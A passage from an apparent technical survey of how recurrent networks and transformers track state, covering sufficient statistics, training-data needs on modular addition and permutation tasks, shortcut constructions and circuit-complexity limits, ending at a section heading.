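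Before the query mark, every history gives the same forecast for the next token: 49.5% for a 0, 49.5% for a 1 and 1% for a query mark. So the smallest summary that predicts the next token has only three values: "no query yet", "query after an even number of ones" and "query after an odd number of ones". A recurrent network cannot maintain this summary, because when a query mark arrives, the state "no query yet" does not determine which of the other two values comes next. The network has to track parity from the first bit, although parity does not affect any next-token forecast until the query arrives. The smallest summary that predicts the whole future has four values, because it also separates even from odd before the query.

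A transformer could use the three-valued summary. Its final-layer vector could be the same after every history without a query, because the transformer can attend to the earlier bits and compute their parity at the query mark.

Taken literally, the definition makes the three-valued summary the minimal sufficient statistic for x_{t+1}, but a recurrent network cannot carry that summary. The definition fits recurrent networks only if it refers to the whole future. For modular addition, the next-step and whole-future versions coincide when the training data give the running remainder as the target after every number, because the state needed for the next answer is then also the state needed for all later ones.

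Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove the general point with an even smaller source, which produces ACA or BCB with equal probability. The second letter is always C, so a perfect next-token predictor may represent the histories A and B by the same vector, which then cannot determine the last letter.

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead does not guarantee that its hidden state is sufficient. Hu and colleagues use four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, in which the first letter determines whether the other two are the same or different. After either D or S, the second letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. A model that predicts each position separately can therefore treat D and S alike and still predict perfectly, because only the two letters together distinguish D from S. Wang and Dai show that predicting the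 next k tokens jointly is also insufficient for any k. Their source emits a random bit, then k unrelated random bits, then the first bit again. The best summary for predicting the next k tokens leaves out the first bit, which is needed to predict the token after them.

Shalizi and Shalizi's algorithm for finding predictive states in data has a separate stage for this reason. It first groups histories by their forecast for the next symbol. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same new symbol, and repeats this until no such group remains. Applied to complete histories of the query source, the second stage splits "no query yet" into even and odd, because a query mark sends even and odd histories to different groups. Shalizi and Shalizi also warn against standard methods for giving an automaton a fixed update rule, because these can mix histories with different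 next-symbol forecasts, which restores the update condition but violates the read-out condition.

The same idea can be added to a transformer's training. Teoh and colleagues train a small extra network to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token, and they train the transformer to make this prediction possible. For the query source, the vectors after the query mark differ between even and odd histories, so the vectors before it would have to differ too. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both the vector prediction and the next-token forecast are exact, the final-layer vector is sufficient for the whole future. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts the method and writes the update as the old vector plus a learned correction. Both papers use it because unrestricted look-back puts no pressure on a transformer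 to compress its history.

All these results assume perfect prediction, which is a strong assumption. For the query source, a network that ignores parity and guesses the answer loses one bit per sequence of 101 tokens on average. Its average error is only about 0.01 bits per token above the minimum of roughly 1.06, even though half of its answers are wrong. A recurrent network with next-token error very close to the minimum can therefore still fail to represent a distinction that matters a great deal on rare occasions.

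### Nothing enforces minimality

The derivation above gives a lower limit on what the state must contain, but no upper limit. A network that stores only the parity of a list makes the same forecasts, with the same training error, as one that stores the whole list and has an output layer powerful enough to work out the parity. The same is true of the two coin-counting networks in the first section. When Ebrahimi and colleagues describe h_t as minimal, they are describing an ideal solution. Minimality does not follow from their equation or from the recurrent architecture.

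Minimality is also different from size because, as Wang and Dai note, it concerns the information a summary contains, not the space it takes up. A vector of 768 numbers is a minimal statistic for parity if it takes exactly two values, one for even histories and one for odd. The single number v above is not minimal, because it takes a different value for every list.

A trained network rarely produces exactly the same vector for two different histories with the same parity. Its state is therefore not minimal by the strict definition, even if the differences are tiny and never affect a forecast. A practical test of minimality has to allow for such differences. A later section covers these tests and whether training tends to merge equivalent states.

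### What each architecture carries forward

The table compares the main designs. The sizes are calculated from the dimensions that Ebrahimi and colleagues reported for the models they trained. An LSTM carries forward a second vector, called the cell state, alongside its hidden vector, so both are counted.

A fixed-size state can be large. The paper's Mamba model has six layers, each with a state of 512 × 64 numbers, for a total of 196,608. The paper's transformer stores 3,072 numbers per token, so its cache reaches that size only after 64 tokens. The longest lists used to compare Mamba with the other models had ten numbers, too few for a shortage of memory to matter, though Mamba's inability to look back still could.

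| Architecture | Carried forward | Size | Can it re-read the past? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Hidden vector and cell vector | Fixed: 1,536 numbers | No |
| Linear recurrent model | One state per layer | Fixed: 256 numbers in the simplest model, 196,608 in Mamba | No |
| Sliding-window attention | Keys and values of the last w tokens in each layer | Grows until it holds w tokens, then stays fixed | Only the last w tokens in each layer |
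| Full attention | Keys and values of every token in each layer | Grows by 3,072 numbers per token | Yes, all of it |
| Hybrid model | Recurrent states and a key-value cache | Grows with length, unless all its attention layers use a window | Yes, through its attention layers |

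## Does a step-by-step state update reduce the number of training examples needed?

A step-by-step state update reduces the number of training examples needed on simple state-tracking tasks. In one comparison on sums modulo 5, a transformer needed about two million training lists, an LSTM needed 80 and a linear recurrent model needed 10. But when the training data showed the answers in a different place, the transformer needed only 1,700 lists and beat both recurrent models.

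These figures come from Ebrahimi and colleagues, who trained networks more than 200,000 times to measure how much data each design needs. Earlier studies had mostly tested transformers on sequences longer than any in their training data, where they often fail. This study tested whether transformers also need more data when the training set covers every length in the test.

### The tasks and the training data

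The main task is modular addition, with moduli from 2 to 100 and lists of at most 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers. Every number is a single token, even if it has two digits. The other task is permutation composition, in which each input rearranges five objects and the answer is their arrangement after all the inputs are applied in turn. Unlike in addition, the order of the inputs matters.

The training data show the answers in one of three formats. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and modulus 5, they are:

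- Final answer only: the model reads the list and must produce 0.
- Chain of thought: the model reads the whole list and then writes the running remainders 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.
- Aligned answers: the model gives the running remainder at each number, so it answers 2 at the first number, 3 at the second, and so on.

The researchers also varied the lengths of the training lists. Fixed-length data contain only lists of the maximum length. Mixed-length data draw each length at random from two up to the maximum. Short-to-long data include every list of two numbers, then every list of three, and so on until the training set is full. No list appears twice.

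They compared a six-layer transformer of width 256, a one-layer LSTM with a hidden vector of 768 numbers, and a one-layer dense state-space model with a state of 256 numbers. The state-space model, called the "dense model" from now on, is the linear update h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t−1} from the first section, in which each input selects a full matrix.

### Searching for N*

The minimal sample size N* is the smallest training set with which a model learns the task. The search starts from the largest set allowed, which is 16 million lists, or all available lists if there are fewer. If the model fails on this set, the search stops and records a failure. Otherwise, it repeatedly divides the size by 1,000 until the model fails, then repeatedly halves the gap between the largest failing size and the smallest successful one, for at most 20 steps.

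At each size, the researchers tried up to 15 configurations, combining three learning rates with five random seeds, and needed only one to succeed. A run succeeded if its error on validation lists, which the model never trained on, fell below a strict threshold within 250,000 training steps of 64 lists each. The validation set had 2,000 lists, or at most 20% of the data when fewer lists existed.

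### Learning from final answers

When the training data give only the final answer, the model has to learn to compute the running remainder without examples of it. The table gives N* for mixed-length data.

| Task | Model | Up to 5 numbers | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 37 | 549 | fails | fails |
| Parity | LSTM | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Parity | Dense model | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |
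| Modulo 5 | Transformer | 2.6K | fails | fails | fails |
| Modulo 5 | LSTM | 387 | 707 | fails | fails |
| Modulo 5 | Dense model | 118 | 285 | 1K | 1.1K |
| Modulo 10 | Transformer | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Modulo 10 | LSTM | 2.2K | 8.6K | fails | fails |
| Modulo 10 | Dense model | 573 | 2.2K | 4.5K | fails |

Only about 2.1 million lists of zeros and ones have between two and 20 entries. The transformer trained on the parity of nearly all of them and still did not get the remaining 2,000 right in the time allowed, while the LSTM needed only 64 training lists. With up to ten entries, the transformer did learn parity, but it needed more than a quarter of all possible lists, compared with about 1% for the LSTM.

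The recurrent models needed far fewer training examples when some of the lists were short. For sums modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, the dense model needed 10.9 million examples if every list had 20 numbers, about 1,000 if the lengths were mixed, and 132 if it trained on the shortest lists first. A list of two numbers shows one entry of the transition table, while the answer to a list of 20 depends on 19 steps whose intermediate results are not in the training data. A recurrent architecture therefore does not guarantee that training will find the single-step rule, even though the model has to compute the answer one step at a time.

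### Learning from running answers

Running answers help every model, but transformers and recurrent networks need them in different places. For sums modulo 5 with mixed lengths up to 20, N* is:

| Format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | fails | fails | 1K |
| Chain of thought | 1.7K | 68.1K | fails |
| Aligned answers | 2M | 80 | 10 |

Chain of thought lets the transformer read its own earlier answers, as the next section discusses. With chain of thought, a recurrent network has to write the first running remainder after reading the last number, so its state must hold either the whole list or all the remainders. The running remainder alone is no longer a sufficient statistic, so a bias towards keeping only that remainder does not help.

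Aligned answers show the single-step rule directly and reward a network for having the current remainder in its state at every step, which the step-by-step state-update bias is supposed to favour anyway. For parity, the LSTM needed two lists of up to 30 entries and the dense model needed one. These small numbers are less surprising than they sound, because parity has only four transitions and a single list of 30 entries shows each of them several times.

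The dense model's N* falls as lists get longer, since longer lists contain more labelled steps. For sums modulo 100 with fixed lengths, it drops from 12.5K lists of five numbers to 3K lists of 30. The LSTM's N* also falls with length for moduli up to 15, but not for the largest moduli. At modulus 100, it rises from 12.8K to 23.7K.

### Where the transformer needs fewer examples

The transformer does best with chain of thought and a single fixed length. The next table compares it in that setting, on lists of exactly 30 numbers, with the recurrent models in the aligned format that suits them.

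| Modulus | Transformer, chain of thought | LSTM, aligned answers | Dense model, aligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 31 | 6 |
| 10 | 70 | 130 | 17 |
| 20 | 135 | 798 | 78 |
| 50 | 470 | 7.4K | 874 |
| 100 | 1.6K | 23.7K | 3K |

At moduli of 50 and above, the transformer needs the fewest examples of the three.

A rough count of the transitions in the training data suggests why. Addition modulo 100 has a table of 10,000 transitions. With chain of thought, the transformer needed about 2,500 lists of five numbers, which contain about 10,000 randomly chosen transitions. Because some repeat, about 37% of the table never appears, so the transformer must have inferred the missing entries from the regularity of addition. The dense model needed about 12,500 lists of the same length, which cover more than 99% of the table.

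A model can learn from fewer examples by applying one transition table at every position, or by working out the table without seeing all of it. Recurrence helps with the first, and these results suggest that the transformer was better at the second.

### Short lists first

Training on the shortest lists first distinguishes the models most clearly, because it tests whether they generalize from short lists to long ones. For sums modulo 10 with up to five numbers, the transformer needed 11,000 examples with chain of thought and 11,200 with aligned answers, close to the 11,100 possible lists of two, three or four numbers. For sums modulo 20, it needed 168,600 and 172,600 examples, respectively, compared with 168,400 such lists.

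The transformer therefore learned to handle five-number lists only after it had trained on nearly all the shorter ones and begun to see lists of five. What it had learned from the shorter lists did not carry over. The recurrent models behaved similarly when they had to use chain of thought.

With aligned answers, the dense model needs far less training data, and its N* is almost exactly the size of the transition table. The ranges below cover the four maximum lengths.

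| Modulus m | Entries in the table (m²) | N* of the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25–30 |
| 10 | 100 | 101–102 |
| 15 | 225 | 225–228 |
| 20 | 400 | 396–405 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5K |
| 75 | 5,625 | 5.6K |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10K–16.4K |

There are m² lists of two numbers, and each gives a different entry of the table. The obvious explanation is that these lists give the model every entry once, which is all the information it needs for lists of any length.

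But the validation rules exclude the simplest version of this. Ebrahimi and colleagues set aside up to 20% of the lists of each length for validation. The parity results suggest that they withheld close to the full 20% when few lists existed. The transformer learned parity for lists of up to ten entries from 824 examples, although there are 1,020 lists with fewer than ten entries. Withholding 20% of those leaves 816, so the 824 examples could include a few lists of ten.

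If the same share applied to sums modulo 10, the training set of 101 lists would have contained 80 lists of two numbers and 21 lists of three. The lists of three would cover, by chance, about seven of the 20 table entries missing from the lists of two, and the model would have had to infer the remaining 13 or so from the entries it saw. The match with m² is too regular to dismiss, but it does not show that the model memorises the table one entry at a time.

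The fixed-length results independently support the table's importance. A list of L numbers with aligned answers contains L − 1 transitions. At modulus 10, the dense model's N* corresponds to between 370 and 490 transitions for every length from 5 to 30, while random draws take about 520 transitions on average to cover all 100 entries. At modulus 100, N* corresponds to 50,000 to 87,000 transitions, and full coverage takes about 98,000. The dense model therefore learns the task at about the point where it has seen nearly the whole table, which takes fewer examples when the lists are longer.

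### The sharing factor

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the transfer between lengths with a sharing factor:

κ = (N* for length 2 + N* for length 3 + … + N* for length L) / (N* for all these lengths together)

The numerator of κ is the total data needed by separate models that each learn one length. If a model learns a single rule that works at every length, one joint training set replaces many separate ones and κ is well above 1. If it learns each length separately, κ is about 1. If κ is below 1, learning the lengths together requires more data than learning them separately.

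For example, the transformer with chain of thought needs about 30 lists to learn sums modulo 5 at one length. Nine lengths cost about 300 lists separately, but the transformer needs about 1,100 to learn them all at once, so κ = 0.28. The results for both tasks are:

| Task and format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 5, final answer only | 0.82 | 21.09 | 35.13 |
| Modulo 5, chain of thought | 0.28 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
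| Modulo 5, aligned answers | 1.12 | 4.10 | 9.83 |
| Permutations, final answer only | 1.34 | 298.38 | 42.97 |
| Permutations, chain of thought | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Permutations, aligned answers | 0.78 | 4.55 | 8.76 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret values far below 1 as a sign that solutions for different lengths compete for space in the network. Values slightly below 1 have a simpler explanation. Mixed-length data contain about equally many lists of each length, so a model that learns the lengths separately needs enough data for the hardest length, which gives it more than it needs for the others. This can't explain 0.28, because with chain of thought, each length learned separately takes nearly the same number of examples.

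κ compares a model only with itself, so it doesn't say which model is more efficient. With chain of thought, the transformer has the lowest κ in the modulo 5 comparison, but it needs 1,100 lists for lengths up to ten while the LSTM needs 28,400. The transformer's 0.82 for final answers also can't cover the same lengths as the other values in its row. It could not learn ten-number lists in that format, so the figure must come from shorter ones.

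The permutation results show that the pattern can also hold when order matters, but they probably do not show that it holds for many states. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and each is supposed to be a separate token. The dense model's joint training set with aligned answers averages roughly 20 lists of six inputs, which is too few to show every permutation even once, so the experiment probably used a smaller set of permutations as inputs.

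Two newer transformer designs, based on Llama 3 and Pythia, gave similar patterns. Mamba fell between the transformer and the other recurrent models, and its solutions were also largely separate for each length. Mamba meets all three conditions from the previous section, so recurrence alone is not enough to make a model share one solution across lengths, and the kind of update also matters. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) found that a one-layer Mamba could not learn parity even on lists of the lengths it trained on.

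### Lists twice as long

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested the trained models on lists twice as long as the longest in their training data. With aligned answers and fixed or mixed lengths, both the LSTM and the dense model scored at least 98% at every modulus. With chain of thought, the dense model scored at most 3%. Across formats and architectures, models with a high κ passed this test, and those with κ near or below 1 failed.

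When trained with final answers only on parity lists of exactly five entries, the dense model got every list of ten wrong. It got every list of twice the training length right when the training lists had exactly 10, 20 or 30 entries.

This is what would happen if the model tracked the parity of the zeros instead of the ones. In a list of five, the two parities are always opposite, so the model gets the correct answer if its output layer reverses the parity of the zeros. In a list of ten, the two parities are equal, so the reversed answer is always wrong. The problem does not arise when the training and test lengths are both even. Mixed-length training rules out this solution, and after it the model got every longer list right.

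A model that counts zeros still updates its state at every step and predicts perfectly on the training distribution. The step-by-step state-update bias does not determine which state a model tracks, so the training data must determine it.

Doubling the length is also a fairly easy test. Chung and colleagues trained models on lists of up to 60 numbers and tested them on lists of up to 1,000. On sums modulo 6, none of their eleven linear recurrent models kept 90% accuracy beyond 400 numbers, while both nonlinear models kept it up to 1,000. A later section explains why.

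### What theory says about the saving

Ebrahimi and colleagues' results are empirical, but related mathematical work explains part of the advantage. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that must predict the product of k elements of a group. A group is a set of reversible operations that can be chained, such as modular additions or permutations.

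For modular addition, the idea is to place each remainder x on a circle at the angle 2πx/m. Adding remainders then amounts to multiplying the corresponding complex numbers. A network with one hidden layer that reads the whole list at once has to build a product of k factors from units that can only add their inputs and raise the total to a power. For two factors this is easy:

z₁z₂ = [(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²] / 4

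For k factors, the corresponding formula uses all 2^k combinations of plus and minus signs. Marchetti and colleagues found that a hidden layer of (k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × ⌊m/2⌋ units is enough to add k numbers modulo m (⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down). They also proved that the exponential growth is unavoidable in general. For m = 5, the formula gives 12 units for two numbers, about 11,000 for ten and 22 million for twenty. Results from 2,205 training runs were consistent with this growth.

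A recurrent network can reuse the two-number solution at every step. It combines the first two numbers, then combines the result with the third, and so on. It therefore needs 12 units for a list of any length.

This result is about network size, and it shows only that good recurrent weights exist. Marchetti and colleagues constructed those weights and did not prove that gradient descent finds them, although recurrent networks they trained on one type of group had a similar structure. They also show that a deep feed-forward network can get the saving, which comes from breaking the sum into two-number steps. It combines neighbouring numbers in pairs, then combines the results, and finishes in log₂ k layers.

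The two designs still differ in how many weights the data must determine. The feed-forward network has a separate copy of the two-number rule at each place in the list, while the recurrent network has only one copy. Du, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional or Recurrent Neural Network?*, worked out what such sharing is worth in a simple case. Their recurrent network has the linear update

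h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

and outputs the sum of the entries of the final state. Each input x_t is a vector of d numbers, the state has r numbers and the sequence has L steps. The output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so a fully connected network could learn it as L × d separate weights. In the recurrent network, the weights on x_t must equal the sum of the rows of A^(L−t) B, so two matrices determine all of them.

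Du and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to r(d + L) for the recurrent network when r is smaller than d, and to L × d for the fully connected network. With d = 1,000, L = 50 and r = 10, these are 10,500 and 50,000, so the recurrent network needs roughly a fifth of the data. The advantage shrinks as the state gets larger and disappears when r is close to L. The proof assumes that the data come from a network of this form and that the learner finds the best-fitting weights. It covers only outputs that are linear in the inputs, which excludes modular addition.

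The comparison is with a fully connected network, and transformers also use the same weights at every position. In fact, theory gives no reason to expect a transformer's data needs to explode with length. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, studied the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The number of examples that guarantees good generalisation in the worst case is proportional to it. For a transformer with W weights and D layers reading T tokens, they prove that the VC dimension grows no faster than

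D × W × log(T × W)

The bound is for a transformer that replaces the usual attention weights with "hard" attention, which uses only the best-matching positions. For a transformer with 4.7 million weights, doubling the sequence from 10 to 20 tokens raises the bound by about 4%. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments with aligned answers modulo 5, the same change raised N* from 14,500 to two million.

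The two findings are compatible. For a six-layer transformer of that size, D × W alone is 28 million, more than the 16 million lists the experiments allowed. The bound concerns the amount of data at which any weights that fit the training set will also generalise. With less data, only some of the weights that fit will generalise, and the outcome depends on which ones training finds. All the values of N* lie in this range, where inductive bias matters. The bound also assumes that the learner finds weights that fit the data, which a fixed number of training steps does not guarantee.

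### How far the experiments reach

N* is defined as the training set size at which a model learns "reliably", but one success in 15 attempts is enough. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, at least one of the 15 would succeed 54% of the time. N* is therefore closer to the smallest training set with which a model can learn the task. It could favour a design whose results vary more between seeds. Success at any point in training also counts, even if the model would have got worse later.

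A recorded failure is weaker evidence than a recorded number of examples, because it means that the model failed with the largest training set and the search did not then try smaller ones. Some failures look like chance. With final answers only, the transformer failed on sums modulo 3 with mixed lengths up to five but succeeded with short-to-long data, although the largest training set contains the same lists in both cases. The dense model failed on sums modulo 15 with up to ten numbers but succeeded with up to 20. Small differences between entries therefore mean little, but gaps of a hundredfold or more are too large to be explained by chance.

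The step limit matters more for large training sets. Every run had 250,000 steps of 64 lists, so a model could go through 37 lists hundreds of thousands of times, two million lists eight times, and 16 million lists only once. A transformer that failed might have succeeded with longer training, in which case the experiment measured speed of learning as well as need for data.

Differences in model size don't explain the results. Excluding embeddings and output layers, the transformer and the LSTM each have about 4.7 million weights. The dense model has about 16.8 million and needs the least data in most settings, although a model with more weights would be expected to need more data. A two-layer transformer and an LSTM with a hidden vector of 256 gave similar trends, but the two-layer transformer needed more data on some of the hardest tasks. For example, it needed 209,200 lists instead of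 19,100 for chain of thought modulo 100 with mixed lengths up to 30.

The tasks are a larger limitation. They use random numbers and permutations, which have no grammar or meaning, and each has one correct state to track, with at most 120 possible values. An inductive bias reduces the number of training examples needed when it suits the task, as step-by-step updating suits state tracking, but can increase that number when it doesn't.

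Chen and Chen (2025), in *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models*, show this for a different bias, found in linear recurrent models whose update is the same for every input. Such a model acts as a filter that amplifies some frequencies in the input sequence and weakens others. It needs fewer examples to learn patterns at the amplified frequencies than at the others. Chen and Chen estimated from the training data which frequencies were related to the correct answers and set the model's starting weights to amplify those. This helped mainly when labelled data were scarce and the standard starting weights favoured the wrong frequencies. The gain did not always last through longer training.

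## How do transformers track a state without a recurrent update?

A transformer can learn to add a list of numbers modulo 5, although nothing in its design carries a running remainder from one number to the next. It can read the whole list at once, so it can group the additions instead of doing them in order. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2022) proves that such regrouping is possible for every system with finitely many states. The resulting computations, called shortcuts, find the state after T inputs using a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. One state update per layer would require as many layers as inputs, but language models read thousands of tokens and have at most a few hundred layers.

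### Adding in pairs

Take the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, 4, 1, 3 and modulus 5. A recurrent network goes through the remainders 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, 4, 0, 3, and each one has to wait for the one before it. A network with three layers can reach the same answer in three rounds, using the pairing method from the previous section:

- Layer 1 adds neighbours: 2+1, 0+3, 4+4 and 1+3 give 3, 3, 3 and 4.
- Layer 2 adds those results in pairs: 3+3 and 3+4 give 1 and 2.
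- Layer 3 adds the last two: 1+2 gives 3.

Doubling the length of the list adds one layer, so adding T numbers takes log₂ T layers, rounded up, or five layers for 30 numbers. The method works because addition is associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms does not affect the result. It also works for composing permutations, which is associative even though the order can matter. Linear recurrent models use the same property to train in parallel by merging neighbouring steps.

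If the network is trained to output the running remainder at every number, it needs all eight remainders, not only the last. Each position can compute its own by adding the number one place back in layer 1, the subtotal two places back in layer 2, and the subtotal four places back in layer 3. The eighth position then covers two numbers after the first layer, four after the second and all eight after the third. This takes 17 additions instead of seven, but they can be done in three parallel steps.

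For systems whose updates are not additions, each subtotal becomes a table that lists, for every possible starting state, the state a block of inputs leads to. The network combines two neighbouring blocks by looking up the first table's results in the second. In modular addition a single number replaces the table, because adding 3 shifts every remainder by the same amount. The width of Liu and colleagues' general construction grows with the square of the number of states, which makes the construction impractical for a system with as many states as a chess board.

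A transformer has separate weights in each layer, so for a list of 20 items it has to learn the rule for combining subtotals five times. This repetition can explain only a small part of why it needs much more data with aligned answers. A transformer can represent the tree of subtotals, but training may not find it easily.

### When a fixed number of layers is enough

One transformer layer can compute the parity of a list of bits. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the list computes the proportion of ones, which gives the count once the length is known. The feed-forward part then maps the count to odd or even. Longer lists don't need more layers, but they do need a wider feed-forward part, because its output must switch between odd and even each time the count goes up by one.

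Averaging over positions is essential here. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute parity in formal models where each attention head reads only a single position.

Counting also works for rearrangements of three objects in a circle, even though the order of the rearrangements matters. Each rearrangement is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, sometimes followed by a flip. A flip reverses the direction of every later rotation. For each position, the network can first determine whether the number of earlier flips is odd, and negate the rotation at that position if it is. It then adds the signed rotations modulo 3.

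Liu and colleagues extend this with Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's 1965 theorem that any finite automaton can be built from simple parts that feed into one another. An automaton is solvable if it needs only modular counters and memory cells that an input can overwrite. Every solvable automaton has a shortcut whose depth depends on the number of states, not the length of the list. An automaton that tracks permutations is solvable for up to four objects but not for five.

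*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this ranking with the more familiar example of program variables. If a program assigns each variable only once, tracking a variable means looking up its value. If the program overwrites variables with fixed values, the most recent write gives the current value. Solvable problems allow limited interaction between variables, and the hardest class allows any interaction.

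### Five objects and circuit complexity

Whether a fixed number of layers could still handle permutations of five objects depends on an open question about two classes of problems:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers. A gate may have any number of inputs and can test whether enough of them are 1. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length.
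- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs, when the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier proofs that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0, a class contained in NC1. The connection is intuitive, since an attention head adds up information from any number of positions in one step, much as a TC0 gate does.

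David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC1, which means that a simple translation turns any NC1 problem into a list of such permutations. His method represents a true statement by a particular permutation and a false one by leaving the objects where they are. To test whether two statements are both true, it applies the first permutation, applies the second, undoes the first and undoes the second. If either statement is false, the steps cancel out. If both are true, some rearrangement remains, and with five objects one can choose the permutations so that this rearrangement can itself represent "true" in another test, which allows tests to be nested to any depth. With four objects or fewer, enough nesting always puts the objects back where they started.

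If a transformer of fixed depth could compose permutations of five objects at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be equal. Complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but apparently no one had proved it as of late November 2026. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), from that month, still states the limit on transformers as conditional. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), dated 25 November, describes AI-generated proofs in complexity theory, but none that separates these classes.

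Merrill and colleagues point out that the task can also come up in code, when a model has to predict the final values of five variables after a program repeatedly swaps them.

The theorem concerns one network on lists of unlimited length, so it does not prevent a network from handling long finite lists. If each layer performs one round of pairing, six layers can handle 64 inputs and 32 layers can handle about four billion. The theorem also does not apply to modular addition, whose group is solvable. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, a six-layer transformer failed to learn sums of up to 20 numbers because training did not find a solution, even though the network had more than enough depth for one.

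### What trained transformers learn

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with one to 16 layers on 19 automata, including permutations of five objects. They used at most a million random lists of 100 inputs and trained the networks to predict the state at every position. With enough layers, the networks reached over 99% accuracy on new lists for every automaton. These figures are from the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable, with accuracy sometimes falling later in a run. *The Lagrangian Brain* reports a much worse result for five-object permutations. Its two- and six-layer transformers were exact on at most 14.4% of strings of length 40, which was within their training range.

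The shortcuts were also fragile outside the training distribution. A network that computes parity by counting has to learn the answer for each count, but some counts are very rare in training. A fair random list of 100 bits contains 75 or more ones only about three times in ten million. As expected, accuracy fell on lists with unusual numbers of ones, and it fell sharply on lists longer than those in training. An LSTM remained perfectly accurate in both tests. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that the network had seen the later positions, helped with longer lists but did not solve the problem.

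Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated which method the networks use. They mostly started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, and trained it further to predict the current arrangement at every position in lists of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The methods differ in how quickly information moves along the list. If the model updated the state one step per layer, the first two, three and four positions would hold their correct states after one, two and three layers, respectively. If it used a tree, the first two, four and eight positions would hold theirs after the same numbers of layers. With counting alone, every position would hold its state after a fixed number of layers.

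They tested this in two ways:

- **Probing** trains a simple linear classifier to read the current arrangement from the model's internal vectors at a given layer. It shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it.
- **Patching** changes the first permutation in the list, which changes the answer, and then restores the original internal vectors for the first few positions at one layer. If the original answer returns, the model was still relying on those positions at that layer.

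Both tests showed the tree's doubling pattern in some of the trained models. The others first computed whether the total permutation was even or odd, which takes only counting, and then worked out the rest with a tree. Patching confirmed that these models handled the two parts separately. When Li and colleagues restored the early positions at a middle layer, the models' answers were right except for parity, because the parity had already moved to the last position.

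Models that used only the tree learned faster than the mixed models and generally stayed accurate on longer lists. Both kinds were accurate up to about the training length, then deteriorated steeply. In the mixed models, the parity of the answer stayed correct on longer lists than the answer itself did.

Which of the two methods a model learned could depend on the order of the training examples alone. GPT-2 models split about evenly between them, while Pythia models tended to learn the tree if they were pretrained and the mixed method if they were not. Training on parity first pushed models towards the mixed method. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating, which is unsurprising for lists of 100, since Pythia-160M has only 12 layers. But they also found no model that relied on counting alone for three objects, although a method with a fixed number of layers exists for that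 case. Marchetti and colleagues list as an open question when training favours such shortcuts.

These models were trained on artificial lists, and their behaviour may not carry over to ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined language models on stories in which the state of things changes several times. The models retrieved the relevant information and combined it at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than building up the state as they read.

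### When the state ends up too deep

A transformer layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that this makes transformers fundamentally unsuited to state tracking. If each state depends on the previous state and the new input, every update has to happen at least one layer higher than the last, until the model runs out of layers. Running the same layers several times allows more updates, but still a limited number. Adding depth may not be enough either, since in *The Lagrangian Brain* a transformer that repeated its layers once per input symbol still did not match the exact rule.

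A transformer can lose track of a state after a single inference. Mozer and colleagues give the example of Fred, who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash advised him on footwear for a river bank, then said the bank very likely had a cash machine. An earlier study of another model, Gemma 2, had found that "bank" was still ambiguous in the shallow layers and that only the deep layers resolved it to a river bank. When a model reads a later question, its shallow layers cannot use a conclusion reached in the deep ones and may fall back on the association between banks and cash machines. Mozer and colleagues attribute this error to the architecture, though they say newer models are much less prone to it.

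A shortcut avoids the problem if the updates can be combined without knowing the current state, as in the tree. That is harder when the model needs the current state to work out what an update means, as when the meaning of a sentence depends on what has happened so far. Many other tasks require no updating. Remembering one bit across a long gap was hard for the recurrent networks of the 1990s, but a transformer looks it up. A transformer can also track the locations of two people separately, instead of maintaining one state for the whole scene.

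Designs such as *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) address the depth problem by passing the output of deep layers to the next position. A later section covers recurrent updates.

### Writing the state down

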